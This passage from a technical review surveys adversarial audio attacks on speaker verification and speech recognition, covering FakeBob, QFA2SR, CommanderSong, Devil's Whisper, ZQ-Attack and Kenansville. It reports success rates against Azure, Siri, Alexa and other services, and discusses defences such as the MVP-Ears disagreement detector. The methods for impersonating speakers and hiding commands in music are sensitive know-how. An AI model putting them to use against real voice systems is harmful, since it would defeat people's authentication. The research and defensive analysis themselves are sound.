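Avoiding recognition is the easiest goal. Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, trained two networks to tell apart 251 people reading audiobooks. One was a small convolutional network with 219,000 weights, and the other was a time-delay neural network (TDNN), a common design in speaker recognition, with about 4.4 million. At an SNR of about 30 dB, perturbations made on the small network cut the TDNN's accuracy from 87% to 36%. Those made on the TDNN cut the small network's accuracy from 98% to 8%.

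The two networks were trained on the same recordings and used the same log-mel features, which probably helped the attack transfer. They also had to assign each recording to one of the 251 speakers, so the attack succeeded if it produced any of the 250 wrong labels. The experiment shows that errors transfer at a fairly low perturbation level, but not that an attacker could impersonate a particular person.

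### From i-vectors to x-vectors

Before neural networks became standard, most systems represented a voice as an i-vector, which a statistical model computes from the features of a recording. An x-vector is an embedding from a time-delay neural network (TDNN). In *Adversarial Attacks on GMM i-vector Based Speaker Verification Systems* (2019), Li, Zhong and colleagues made perturbations on i-vector systems and tested them on an x-vector system. A single gradient step raised the score if the two voices belonged to different people and lowered it if they belonged to the same person.

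They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a system accepts impostors as often as it rejects genuine speakers. Guessing gives 50%, and a rate above 50% means the attack has made impostors look more genuine to the system than the real speakers.

| Surrogate model | Target model | No attack | Size 1 | Size 5 | Size 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i-vector, MFCC features | x-vector, MFCC features | 6.6% | 14.1% | 57.4% | 74.3% |
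| i-vector, spectrum features | x-vector, MFCC features | 6.6% | 9.5% | 25.5% | 37.5% |
| i-vector, spectrum features | i-vector, MFCC features | 7.2% | 13.8% | 50.0% | 69.0% |

The sizes are in the units of the surrogate's features, so the first row isn't directly comparable with the others. The first row also overstates the threat. Both of its systems use MFCC features, and Li and colleagues fed the altered features straight into the x-vector system, which an attacker who can only submit audio can't do. For the other two rows, they converted the altered spectrum back into audio first.

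Eight listeners couldn't tell adversarial audio with a perturbation of size 1 from the original. A perturbation of that size raised the surrogate's equal error rate to almost 100%, but raised the x-vector system's only from 6.6% to 9.5%. Substantial transfer required larger perturbations.

The equal error rate also combines the effects of impersonation and of avoiding recognition. Li and colleagues point out that ordinary noise can make a system reject its owner, so they pay more attention to the share of impostors it accepts. On the x-vector system, that share rose by at most about 50 percentage points when they altered the features directly and about 30 when they attacked through audio.

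### FakeBob

*Who is Real Bob?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced FakeBob, an attack that impersonates a chosen speaker by estimating gradients from the scores that a system returns. (These are not the Chen and colleagues who argued that the attacks on DeepSpeech were overfitted.) When FakeBob could query the system under attack, it succeeded 99% of the time at an SNR of about 31 dB.

The transfer tests allowed perturbations 25 times as large, which lowered the SNR to roughly 6 to 10 dB. The attack also kept optimising until the chosen speaker's score was well above the surrogate's threshold. Each system had five enrolled speakers and could reject a voice as unknown.

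| Surrogate model | Target model | Chosen speaker accepted |
|---|---|---|
| i-vector | i-vector, one setting changed | 100% |
| i-vector | i-vector, different training data | 67.5% |
| i-vector | x-vector | 40% |
| i-vector | Gaussian mixture model | 5% |
| Gaussian mixture model | i-vector | 62% |
| Gaussian mixture model | i-vector, different training data | 48% |
| Gaussian mixture model | x-vector | 34% |

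Attacks generally transferred better between similar systems, but the direction of transfer also mattered. Attacks made on the Gaussian mixture model, an older statistical method that describes a voice as a blend of typical sound patterns, transferred well to the i-vector system, but attacks made on the i-vector system almost always failed against the mixture model.

The group also used the mixture model to make 100 adversarial voices and tested them on Microsoft Azure's speaker identification service. At an SNR of 6.8 dB, Azure accepted 26% as the chosen speaker and 41% as one of the five enrolled speakers. Doubling the perturbation limit raised these rates to 34% and 57%, but lowered the SNR to 2.2 dB, which means the perturbation's amplitude was more than three quarters of the speech's.

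Azure's verification service, which required a set phrase, was much harder to fool. It rejected 190 of 200 altered recordings as too noisy and accepted one of the other ten. Chen and colleagues report a 10% success rate based on those ten, but the rate across all 200 is 0.5%.

### Nine open systems compared

Four years later, *QFA2SR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), by several of the same researchers, reported much less transfer between open systems. They first tested a standard attack between every pair of nine systems, using one surrogate at a time. The attacker had to pass as a specific speaker among the ten enrolled. The perturbation could change each sample by at most 2% of the maximum amplitude, which gave a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of about 11 or 12 dB.

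Only 8 of the 72 combinations of surrogate and target had a success rate above 6%, even when the attacker enrolled the surrogate with the same recordings as the target. All eight were among four systems: an i-vector system, two x-vector systems and ECAPA-TDNN, a newer TDNN. The best rate was 47%, from an x-vector system to ECAPA-TDNN. None of the attacks crafted on these four systems worked on any of the four ResNets in the comparison. Attacks between ResNets succeeded at most 4.8% of the time, although all four used the same type of features, training data and scoring method.

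Having to change only one decision is therefore not enough to make an attack transfer. Different input features may be part of the explanation, since the group of four used MFCC or mel-filter features and the ResNets used ordinary spectrograms. But that can't explain why attacks failed to transfer between ResNets. FakeBob's higher transfer rates may be partly due to its louder perturbations and to lenient thresholds, which let in about one impostor in ten without any attack.

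### Crossing one threshold but not another

The decision threshold can turn a partly successful transfer into a complete failure. Suppose an impostor scores s on the target model before the attack, the perturbation adds Δ to the score on the surrogate, and a fraction k of that gain carries over. The target model accepts the impostor only if

s + kΔ ≥ θ

where θ is its threshold. In the 2023 comparison, ECAPA-TDNN had a verification threshold of 0.40 and one of the x-vector systems had a threshold of 0.60. Both use cosine scores. The table keeps these thresholds and uses made-up scores for two impostors. The attack adds 0.50 on ECAPA-TDNN, and half of the gain carries over.

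| | ECAPA-TDNN (surrogate, threshold 0.40) | x-vector system (target, threshold 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| First impostor, before the attack | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| First impostor, after the attack | 0.60, accepted | 0.55, rejected |
| Second impostor, before the attack | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Second impostor, after the attack | 0.70, accepted | 0.65, accepted |

The perturbation transfers equally well for both impostors, but the target accepts only the one whose voice was already closer to the victim's. If the attacker had stopped as soon as the surrogate accepted the voice, the target would have rejected both. A threshold of 0.60 isn't necessarily stricter than one of 0.40, because different models score voices over different ranges. In this case, the x-vector system made more mistakes on ordinary voices.

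Attacks from ECAPA-TDNN to the x-vector system succeeded 4% of the time, while attacks in the opposite direction succeeded 44% of the time, which fits the example. Other differences between the models could also contribute to the gap.

Impersonation is also easier when the attacker's original voice is closer to the target's. FakeBob needed an average of 32 steps to impersonate someone of the same gender on an i-vector system and 140 for someone of a different gender. An attacker who can pass as any enrolled speaker can target the closest voice. For one pair of x-vector systems in the 2023 study, this raised the transfer rate from 39% to 68%.

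Thresholds also limit how much a defender gains by cleaning the audio. When Chen and colleagues applied median smoothing to the input of one of the x-vector systems, the system rejected 85% of their strongest attacks, up from 10%. But the smoothing lowered everyone's score, so the system accepted only 30% of genuine speakers, down from 97%.

### Making perturbations that transfer

QFA2SR, the attack the 2023 paper is named after, lets an attacker prepare the audio without querying the target system. The attacker needs recordings of the victim, but these can differ from the ones the victim used to enrol. The attack starts from an impostor's real speech and changes the standard method in three ways.

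It uses a simpler loss, the negative of the victim's score. Losses borrowed from image classification also push down the scores of other enrolled speakers, which doesn't help if the victim's score stays below the threshold.

It also combines several surrogates. Their scores have very different scales, with thresholds around 0.5 for cosine scores and above 10 for some other scoring methods, so a plain average would mostly follow the systems with the largest numbers. QFA2SR puts each surrogate's loss fₖ on a common scale before adding them up:

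loss = Σₖ (fₖ − μₖ) / σₖ

Here μₖ and σₖ are the running mean and standard deviation of that surrogate's loss during the attack. Against one ResNet, the attack success rate was 2.2% with the best single surrogate, 6.7% with an equally weighted ensemble and 34.5% with this version.

The last change alters the audio or its features at random during the optimisation, much as image attacks resize and pad pictures. The alterations include adding echoes or noise, changing the speed, and removing short stretches of time or frequency bands. Together they raised the success rate between two x-vector systems with different enrolment recordings from 24% to 64%. Removing random frequency bands alone raised it to 36%.

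The full attack still didn't work equally well on every system. When the altered voices were made using the other eight open systems, about 90% got past an x-vector system but only 15% got past a ResNet-18, which accepted 7% of impostors without an attack.

### Commercial services and sound in a room

Chen and colleagues tested QFA2SR on four commercial services, using the i-vector system, the two x-vector systems and ECAPA-TDNN as surrogates. The table shows results for different enrolment recordings, at an SNR of about 11 or 12 dB. The baseline is the best earlier adversarial attack that also doesn't query the service.

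| Service | Attacker's goal | Baseline | QFA2SR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | One chosen speaker of ten | 12.7% | 82.8% |
| iFlytek | One chosen speaker of ten | 15.5% | 39.5% |
| TalentedSoft | One chosen speaker of ten | 6.5% | 27.4% |
| Microsoft Azure | Any of ten speakers | 47.2% | 92.4% |
| iFlytek | Any of ten speakers | 58.0% | 68.0% |
| TalentedSoft | Any of ten speakers | 24.0% | 39.6% |
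| Microsoft Azure | One speaker, set phrase | 13.0% | 61.9% |
| Jingdong | One speaker, set phrase | 12.0% | 66.0% |

These are high rates for systems that the attacker knew nothing about, but for the identification tests they depend on thresholds that the researchers set themselves. Azure, iFlytek and TalentedSoft returned scores and left customers to decide which scores to accept. The researchers chose the threshold with the equal error rate, which was 1.6% for Azure but 14% for iFlytek. A bank would probably choose a stricter threshold, so fewer attacks would succeed. The researchers excluded voices that a service had accepted before the attack, so ordinary false acceptances don't inflate the rates in the table.

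An attacker is much more likely to succeed with a few retries. QFA2SR can prepare many voices and submit the ones that score highest on the surrogates first. With set phrases and at most four attempts, it succeeded in every case on Azure and in 96% of cases on Jingdong. Limiting failed attempts would therefore reduce the risk but not remove it.

Requiring speakers to say a set phrase gives little protection by itself, because an attacker can record the phrase in another voice and the perturbation rarely changes the words. The same problem affects proposals to check the spoken text as well as the voice.

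Kenansville, a signal-processing attack that alters a recording's spectrum, did not transfer. None of its recordings passed as the chosen speaker on any of the services. The attack was originally designed to cause errors, so impersonation is a hard test for it.

Loudspeakers, echoes and microphones all change sound played in a room, so it is harder to control than a digital file. In 2019, Chen and colleagues played some of their altered voices through a loudspeaker, recorded them one metre away and sent the recordings to Azure. The service accepted 70% as the chosen speaker. But they used only voices that had already worked as files, so this is about 18 of the original 100.

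The 2023 tests used real devices and no such selection. From 1.5 metres away, QFA2SR passed as the owner in 60% of attempts on Google Assistant, 46% on Apple's Siri and 70% on Alibaba's TMall Genie. These rates are rough because only six volunteers supplied the voices. In a separate listening test with 126 people, 20% of answers judged the altered speech to come from the same person as the victim's, so the attack doesn't depend on sounding like the victim to people. The perturbation is still audible, since at an SNR of 11 or 12 dB the speech has only about four times its amplitude.

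### Modern speaker encoders

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Scores Know Bob's Voice* (Hwang, Liu and colleagues, March 2026), which attacked five open speaker encoders, the networks that produce the embeddings. The attacker has no recording of the victim but can see the target system's similarity scores. This isn't a pure transfer attack, but it does test whether different encoders arrange voices in similar ways.

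The attacker submits 50 recordings to the target system and notes the score of each against the victim. If a local encoder F arranges voices like the target does, each score should be close to

sᵢ ≈ F(vᵢ) · x

where vᵢ is a recording and x is the embedding that the victim's voice would have in the local encoder. The 50 scores then form a set of linear equations, which the attacker solves for x.

To use this estimate, the attacker still needs audio with the right embedding. Hwang and colleagues compared several ways of making it. One method adjusts a waveform's samples until the local encoder gives it an embedding close to x. Another uses a speech synthesiser fine-tuned to produce speech with a given embedding. They tested the audio from each method at the equal-error threshold and at a stricter one.

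| Target encoder | Adjusted waveform | Adjusted waveform, stricter threshold | Synthesised speech | Synthesised speech, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDimNet-S | 4.7% | 0.2% | 91.7% | 59.8% |
| ReDimNet-M | 6.4% | 0.2% | 85.5% | 44.3% |
| SimAM-ResNet34 | 1.4% | 0.0% | 76.2% | 34.5% |
| SimAM-ResNet100 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 62.2% | 19.9% |
| TitaNet-L | 34.4% | 4.9% | 68.5% | 17.0% |

The high rates for synthesised speech are good evidence that separately trained encoders arrange voices similarly. Four of the targets shared no training data with the local encoder, yet 50 scores were enough to locate the victim's voice. The waveform attack used the same estimate and the same local encoder, so a poor estimate can't explain its low rates. The attack probably exploited details of the local encoder that the other encoders didn't share. TitaNet-L, the exception, was the only target whose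 training data overlapped with the local encoder's.

Similarly, in 2026, changes to speech features transferred better between Whisper and CTC models than most changes to the raw waveform. The synthesised recordings aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, though, because they don't have to resemble any original recording.

Transfer from a single surrogate seems to have become harder since 2019. FakeBob's success rates between different systems were usually 34% or more, while the waveform attack's stayed below 7% on four of the five modern encoders. These rates are only loosely comparable because FakeBob's attacker had recordings of the victim and used loud perturbations. Hwang and colleagues also didn't test QFA2SR, whose ensemble and random alterations might raise the rates on modern encoders as they did on older ones. Attack methods have improved along with the encoders, so an attacker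 today wouldn't necessarily be less successful overall.

It is unknown whether current commercial services are harder to fool. By early 2025, the major providers had restricted or banned academic attacks on their speaker verification services. Hwang and colleagues asked for permission to test these services but didn't get it.

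## Attacks tried on commercial speech systems

Companies that sell speech recognition normally keep their models' weights secret. Between 2018 and 2024, researchers still made commercial products output chosen commands by using transfer, queries or both. The best attack that used transfer alone worked for every command they tried. Most of the attacks hid a short command in music, which is easier than replacing one spoken sentence with another.

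### CommanderSong and iFlytek

*CommanderSong* (2018) describes an attack on a public recogniser built with Kaldi, the toolkit for older hybrid systems. The attack changes a song until Kaldi assigns the song's frames to nearly the same speech sounds as those in a recorded command. When the researchers fed the files directly to Kaldi, it recognised all 12 commands, at SNRs of 14 to 18.6 dB.

The researchers then tested louder versions of three commands, designed to be played through a loudspeaker, on two products from the Chinese company iFlytek. They sent the files directly to a transcription service and played them through a loudspeaker to a voice keyboard on phones. "Open the door" and "good night" had a success rate of 100% on both products. "Airplane mode on" had a rate of 66% on the transcription service and 0% on the keyboard. The success rate in the paper's main test is the share of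 words recognised, so 66% may only mean that the service got two of the three words right.

None of the files, which were optimised on Kaldi alone, worked on DeepSpeech, but a single recording can fool both systems. When the researchers altered ten of their songs further, until DeepSpeech transcribed the chosen command, Kaldi still recognised the command.

Later results fit Abdullah and colleagues' suspicion that iFlytek had fine-tuned the same Kaldi model, but don't confirm it. *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods* (Guo, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of 20 CommanderSong recordings on five services. Of these, 8 worked on iFlytek, 6 on Microsoft and 2 to 4 on each of the others. The gap between iFlytek and Microsoft could easily be due to chance.

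### Transfer with and without queries

Several of the same researchers later attacked products from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM in *Devil's Whisper* (Chen, Yuan et al., 2020). They first tried an improved transfer attack that used only the Kaldi model, then added a second, smaller surrogate for each service. To train it, they sent the service about 1,500 recordings of synthetic speech and kept those the service transcribed correctly. The full attack alternates between the two surrogates and checks some intermediate results on the service.

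| Service (October 2019) | Commands that worked, Kaldi alone | Commands that worked, with queries |
|---|---|---|
| Google, model for phone calls | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Google, model for commands and searches | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Microsoft Bing | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Amazon Transcribe | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| IBM | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Apart from Google's phone-call model, transfer alone worked for 6 of 40 commands, and adding queries raised this to 34. The phone-call model may have been an exception because Kaldi's developers had trained the surrogate on telephone conversations.

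On voice assistants and a simulated IBM device, 26% of commands succeeded without the second surrogate and 98% with it. A command counted as a success if the device carried it out at least twice in up to 30 plays. Chen and colleagues mostly chose recordings that had already worked on the matching online service, so even the 26% doesn't measure transfer alone.

Both surrogates were necessary. Only one of four commands worked on Google's command model when the attack used, without Kaldi, a local model trained on Google's answers to 5,100 queries. Again, only one of four worked when the attack used Kaldi and a second model that had not been trained on Google's answers. Papernot and colleagues' 2016 attack on commercial digit classifiers needed far fewer queries, but it only had to cause an error.

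Devil's Whisper had lower success rates in a later test than the near-perfect ones first reported. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information*, reran the attack on five services with ten commands, and it succeeded in 54% of cases. Three of the services returned no confidence scores, so the researchers had to leave out a step when attacking them. On Google, where they followed the original method, 5 of 10 commands worked.

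Zheng and colleagues' own attack, Occam, had a 100% success rate on all five services at an average SNR of 14.4 dB. But it used up to 30,000 queries per recording to optimise directly on the service's answers, so it isn't evidence of transfer.

### Ensembles, and a comparison with images

Guo and colleagues tested whether combining several surrogates helps, as it does for images. Their surrogates were DeepSpeech, Kaldi and Lingvo, a recogniser from Google. One version of their attack follows the gradient of a randomly chosen surrogate at each step. The other adds up all three gradients, giving less weight to the larger ones so that no single model dominates.

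They made 20 recordings with each version, covering four commands, and tried them on Alibaba, Baidu and iFlytek. The random version worked in 68% of cases and the weighted one in 58%. On the same services, CommanderSong worked in 23% of cases, attacks made on DeepSpeech in about 5%, and attacks made on Lingvo in none. Loudness may explain some of the gap. CommanderSong allowed changes about twice as large as the other two single-model attacks, and the paper gives no SNR for the ensembles.

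Guo and colleagues also argue that transfer depends on different things in speech and in images. A speech recogniser interprets each sound using the sounds around it, so an attack has to push several neighbouring sounds across the target model's decision boundary together. This resembles the argument from sentence length. They add that the decision boundaries of speech recognisers are more irregular than those of image classifiers. They infer this from finding that some speech sounds were harder to change than others, in patterns that differed between models. This inference is a conjecture, because they neither measured the boundaries nor ran a matching experiment on images.

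The researchers' tests of what helps transfer point to more similarity with image attacks than they suggest. They used a single command, "turn off the light", and made 20 recordings with each technique. Without these techniques, 1 or 2 recordings worked on each service. Randomly silencing half the audio samples at each step raised this to between 11 and 13, and averaging gradients over copies at different volumes raised it to between 12 and 14. Image attacks benefit from the same kind of variation.

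Adding random noise during the optimisation had an erratic effect. On a scale where the largest possible sample is 32,767, noise of up to 4,000 produced 8 to 10 successes, noise of up to 12,500 produced none, and noise of up to 20,000 produced 11 or 12. At the highest level, the noise drowned out the music. The researchers also tested each recording on the services every ten steps and counted it as a success if any version worked, so these figures overstate how well an attacker who can't query the services would do.

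### Attacks that use no queries

Two other attacks work without access to the product. Zheng and colleagues' NI-Occam uses gradients from a Kaldi model to build the important parts of a spoken command into another recording. ZQ-Attack, from *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, worked on both commercial products and open recognisers. The table compares these two attacks with the ensembles and with transfer from Kaldi alone.

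| Attack | Products | Commands | Success rate | Average SNR | Commands recognised by listeners after one hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi alone, 2020 | Five speech services | 10 each | 32% | 9–13 dB | Not tested separately |
| NI-Occam, 2021 | Five voice assistants | 10 | 52% | 9.7 dB | 6% |
| Three-model ensembles, 2023 | Three speech services | 4 | 58–68% | Not given | Not tested |
| ZQ-Attack, 2024 | Four speech services | 10 | 100% | 21.9 dB | 3% through loudspeakers, 15% on headphones |
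| ZQ-Attack, 2024 | Four speech services | 20 others | 100% | 22–26 dB | Not tested |
| ZQ-Attack, 2024 | Siri and Alexa | 10 | 100% | 15.8 dB | Not tested separately |

ZQ-Attack's success rates overstate how reliably a single recording works because, as in the tests on open recognisers, a command counted as a success if any of its recordings worked. For Siri and Alexa, the researchers made ten recordings of each command and played each up to three times from about 10 cm away. On average 6.6 of the ten worked, so an attacker with only one recording would succeed about two-thirds of the time. The samples were also small. Even under the lenient rule, ten successes in ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 74%, and 30 in 30 with one of about 90%.

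ZQ-Attack starts from a quiet voice, which would not have been enough by itself. When Chen and colleagues simply mixed synthetic speech into songs at about the same SNR as their attack, seven of eight commands never worked. When Zheng and colleagues tried the same kind of mixture at 7 dB, it succeeded only 20% of the time, although listeners recognised the command in more than 80% of cases. On Siri and Alexa, ZQ-Attack's perturbations had less than a seventh of that mixture's relative power. The optimisation therefore made the command much clearer to the recognisers than to people.

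Listening tests of this kind work only if the listeners don't know what to expect. The *Devil's Whisper* demonstration page advises visitors to play the clips to people who haven't seen the hidden commands, because the words become easier to hear once someone knows them.

The 2026 attack on a commercial voice model isn't comparable with these, because its surrogate shared the product's audio encoder.

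### Products that change

A result on a commercial product applies only to the version tested. In January 2019, Chen and colleagues found that seven recordings made for other products also worked on Apple's Siri. By July they no longer did. Siri also responded to only one of eight recordings in which the researchers had mixed ordinary synthetic speech into songs. They suspect that Apple had made Siri ignore speech over music. If so, the attacks failed mainly for that reason, rather than because the perturbations didn't transfer to a new recogniser.

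The ZQ-Attack paper reports a similar result for KENKU, an earlier attack that needs a few queries. KENKU worked for all ten commands on Microsoft's service and for none on Alibaba's. The paper's only explanation is a guess that Alibaba had updated its system.

Results can also conflict in ways nobody can now resolve. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, 6 of 20 recordings made on DeepSpeech worked on Microsoft's service. In the ZQ-Attack study, the same basic attack failed on that service for all ten commands. If the true success rate were 30%, ten failures in a row would happen only about 3% of the time, so the studies probably differed in some way, perhaps in the songs, the loudness or the version of Microsoft's recogniser.

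Amazon Transcribe, the hardest service for Devil's Whisper to attack, couldn't correctly transcribe some of the commands even in plain synthetic speech. Amazon's Echo always recognised them, and the full attack worked on it for all ten commands. The two products may use different models, so a failed attack on a company's online service doesn't mean that its devices are safe. OpenAI's service differed from the others in the ZQ-Attack study because it ran a public version of Whisper. The researchers treated the model as unknown, but anyone could repeat the test on the same weights.

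### Why signal-processing attacks carry over

Signal-processing attacks exploit feature extraction, which many recognisers share. If two recordings have almost the same MFCC values, every recogniser that uses those values will treat them almost alike, regardless of its weights.

Early attacks of this kind used very noisy audio to make recognisers output chosen commands. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* describes one that distorted a spoken command so that listeners could hardly make out any words, but kept enough of its MFCC features for a recogniser to transcribe it. The audio worked on CMU Sphinx, an open recogniser, and on Google Now, an early voice assistant. Later researchers argued that the same principle would work on Google's and IBM's speech services. Such audio isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense, since anyone nearby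 would notice the noise.

By contrast, the Kenansville attack, described in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019), keeps the speech clear but doesn't let the attacker choose the output. It splits a recording into components such as individual frequencies, removes the weakest ones and rebuilds the sound. In a test with 1,000 common English words, this eventually made all five recognisers fail on at least 85% of the words while people could still understand them.

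When the researchers altered only one speech sound, lasting about 31 milliseconds, the errors also spread to later words. They estimated that such a change would make Facebook's Wit service get seven of the next ten words wrong, compared with two for Google's standard model.

They estimated that attacks made on Google's phone-call model, the hardest to fool, had a 42% to 87% chance of success on the other four recognisers, while attacks made on DeepSpeech, the easiest to fool, had only a 3% to 31% chance. Examples that fool a robust model need more distortion, which is often enough to fool a weaker one too. Google's phone-call model had been the easiest service to attack with examples made on Kaldi, so a model can resist one kind of attack but not another.

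These percentages are estimates, because Abdullah and colleagues didn't replay the recordings on the other recognisers. They calculated

P(f → g) = share of the examples made on f whose distortion is at least the average for g

where f is the model used to make the examples and g is the model they might transfer to. The formula assumes that the amount of distortion decides whether an attack succeeds, whichever word it affects. This could make the estimates too high, but they could also be too low. If f and g were the same model, some examples would fall below the average and the formula would give less than 100%, even though every example had fooled that model.

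DeepSpeech 2, a later version that takes a spectrogram instead of MFCC values, provides better evidence for the role of features. The attack caused the largest relative change in the output of the early convolutional layers, which do much the same job as a fixed feature extractor, and the effect shrank in the recurrent layers. Shared features are probably not the only reason Kenansville transfers, though, since it only has to cause errors. The noisy hidden commands are stronger evidence for the role of features because they produced chosen text.

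The claim that Kenansville doesn't affect listeners is also a little too strong. In a test with 61 people, average accuracy was 98% for unaltered speech and 90% for altered speech. Abdullah and colleagues call the difference insignificant because the p-value of 0.024 was above the 1% threshold they had set, but it would be significant at the more common threshold of 5%.

*Attacks as Defenses* (2022) explains that adding Gaussian noise, which spreads evenly over all frequencies, fills the gaps the attack left and lets the recogniser produce the right text again. An attacker can respond by removing more of the sound, but this makes the speech harder for people to understand.

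### Losses in rooms, on phone lines and in compression

An attack can fail on a product even if the product uses exactly the same model as the attacker, because the sound may change on the way. When a loudspeaker plays a recording, the microphone receives roughly

y = h ∗ (x + δ) + n

where x is the original audio, δ the perturbation and n the background noise. The term h describes the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone, and the symbol ∗ means that delayed and weakened copies of the sound are added together.

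If an echo travels 17 cm further than the direct sound, it arrives half a millisecond later. That delay is half a cycle of a 1,000 Hz tone, so the echo partly cancels the tone. It is a full cycle of a 2,000 Hz tone, so the echo makes that tone louder. Speech usually remains recognizable after such changes because each word contains many redundant cues, but an adversarial perturbation may depend on a precise balance between frequencies, which the room's echoes destroy.

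*CommanderSong* separates this loss from the effect of a new model because its researchers tested played recordings on the same Kaldi system. Files made for direct input typically failed after playback. To make two commands work from 1.5 metres away, the researchers had to allow for noise and lower the SNR from about 15 dB to less than 2 dB, a more than 20-fold increase in perturbation power. Success still depended on the loudspeaker, with one command working 96% of the time through a portable speaker and 60% through a laptop.

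Compression discards details that people are unlikely to hear, and a quiet perturbation consists largely of such details. Phone calls also cut off high frequencies, and they cause further damage by losing data and repeatedly converting the audio between formats.

Lowering a recording's sampling rate and then restoring it removes high frequencies, which gives some idea of how much attacks depend on them. When Guo and colleagues reduced the rate to between 5,200 and 6,000 samples per second, removing everything above 2,600 to 3,000 Hz, at most 2 of their 20 recordings still worked on any one service. Chen and colleagues found that 20% of their recordings still worked at 5,600 samples per second and none at 5,200, while ordinary speech remained recognisable. On every service, at least nine of ZQ-Attack's ten commands still worked at 10,000 samples per second, but that rate preserves frequencies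 up to 5,000 Hz. Telephone lines carry frequencies up to about 4,000 Hz, which is between the limits in these tests.

Kenansville is less vulnerable to this kind of loss because it removes sound instead of adding a delicate pattern. Abdullah and colleagues sent the altered recordings over a mobile network to a phone, and many still caused errors, though the rate varied with the recogniser and how they had split the sound. By their measure of distortion, the network changed the audio almost three times as much as the attack on single speech sounds did.

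Making a perturbation robust to playback can also help it transfer. The CommanderSong recordings that worked on iFlytek were those designed for loudspeakers, and the 2021 attacks from DeepSpeech to Microsoft used a similar method. To find out why an attack played through a loudspeaker failed on a product, a researcher can record the sound at the microphone and give it to the surrogate model. If the surrogate no longer outputs the command, playback and recording alone were enough to break the attack. If it still does, the difference between the two systems is the more likely cause.

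## What poor transfer means for defence and for research

If an attack fools only one speech recogniser, a second one will usually transcribe the same audio differently, and the disagreement reveals the attack. Researchers have built a detector on this idea and drawn other practical conclusions from poor transfer. All of these depend on which attacks a defender expects, and some are less convincing than they once were.

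### Detecting attacks by disagreement

In 2019 Zeng and colleagues presented MVP-Ears, a detector named after multiversion programming, in which separate teams write the same program to make shared flaws unlikely. MVP-Ears protected DeepSpeech 0.1.0 by comparing that system's transcripts with those of DeepSpeech 0.1.1, Google Cloud Speech and Amazon Transcribe.

The detector first converts each transcript into a code for its pronunciation, so that "their" and "there" don't count as a disagreement. It then compares DeepSpeech's code with each of the others using Jaro-Winkler similarity, a score from 0 to 1 based on how many characters two strings share in roughly the same positions, with extra weight for a matching beginning. A simple classifier uses the three scores to label the audio as adversarial or not.

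The test used 2,400 ordinary audiobook recordings and 2,400 adversarial examples that fooled DeepSpeech 0.1.0. Carlini and Wagner's attack produced 1,800 of the adversarial examples, and a black-box method limited to two-word commands produced the rest. The detector was right 99.88% of the time, missing 0.21% of the attacks and flagging 0.04% of the ordinary recordings. Comparison with DeepSpeech 0.1.1 alone gave 99.56% accuracy, even though it is nearly the same system as 0.1.0. Comparison with Kaldi alone gave less than 80%, because Kaldi made too many mistakes on ordinary speech.

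False alarms would probably be more common outside the laboratory, since recognisers also disagree about noisy speech. Zeng and colleagues added noise to 118 recordings at four times the power of the speech, and the detector flagged more than 90% of them. They count this as success against untargeted attacks, but they had not optimised the noise to fool a recogniser, so the result also suggests that the detector would reject most genuine speech in a very loud room. Detection also does little against an attacker who only wants to stop a device from obeying its owner, because the device ignores the owner's command if the detector rejects it.

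Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the detector can also miss an attack whose chosen text resembles the spoken words. For example, changing "turn on the alarm" to "turn off the alarm" alters only two letters.

### Simulated attacks on several recognisers

Zeng and colleagues expected transferable attacks to appear eventually but had none to test. They tried the method described in *CommanderSong*, altering audio first for Kaldi and then for DeepSpeech, but the results fooled only DeepSpeech. So they simulated the similarity scores that transferable attacks would produce. If an attack fooled both DeepSpeech and Google's service, their transcripts would agree as closely as they do on ordinary speech, so the team drew Google's score at random from the ordinary recordings and the other scores from real attacks.

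A detector trained on real attacks caught 99.83% of simulated attacks that also fooled one of the three comparison recognisers, but only 30% to 65% of those that fooled two. Training on one kind of simulated attack sometimes lowered the detection rate for another kind, in the worst case to 10%. Training on every kind that fooled two recognisers raised accuracy on such attacks to 97.22%, but the detector then flagged 3.47% of ordinary recordings as attacks.

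The low rates are more the fault of the classifier than of the idea of comparing recognisers. A simpler rule would flag audio whenever any one recogniser disagrees with DeepSpeech. Zeng and colleagues tested each comparison recogniser separately with a fixed threshold, and each caught at least 99.8% of the real attacks. The simpler rule should catch nearly every attack that fails to fool at least one of them. At those thresholds, the three recognisers raised false alarms on 3.9% to 4.8% of ordinary recordings, so the simpler rule's rate would be between 4.8% and 12.8%. Even at a 5% false alarm rate, someone who gives a device 20 commands a day would have about one rejected every day.

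Neither rule can catch an attack that makes all four recognisers output the same text. The simulation also draws each score independently, but a real attack that fools Google's recogniser probably has a better chance of fooling Amazon's as well.

### Disagreement between modern recognisers

*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of risks to robots and similar systems, still lists MVP-Ears among the defences for speech recognisers, but it seems no one has tested it directly on current models. In the closest recent experiment, *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) compared each recogniser with itself. They ran it in three numerical formats, which round numbers differently, and averaged the WER between the transcripts.

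Rounding hardly changed the transcripts of ordinary speech, but it often damaged targeted attacks. In one test, the researchers created attacks on a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser running in a 32-bit format, then tried them on the same recogniser in a 16-bit format. At least one word of the attacker's sentence was wrong in 83% of cases, although about three-quarters of the words were still correct overall.

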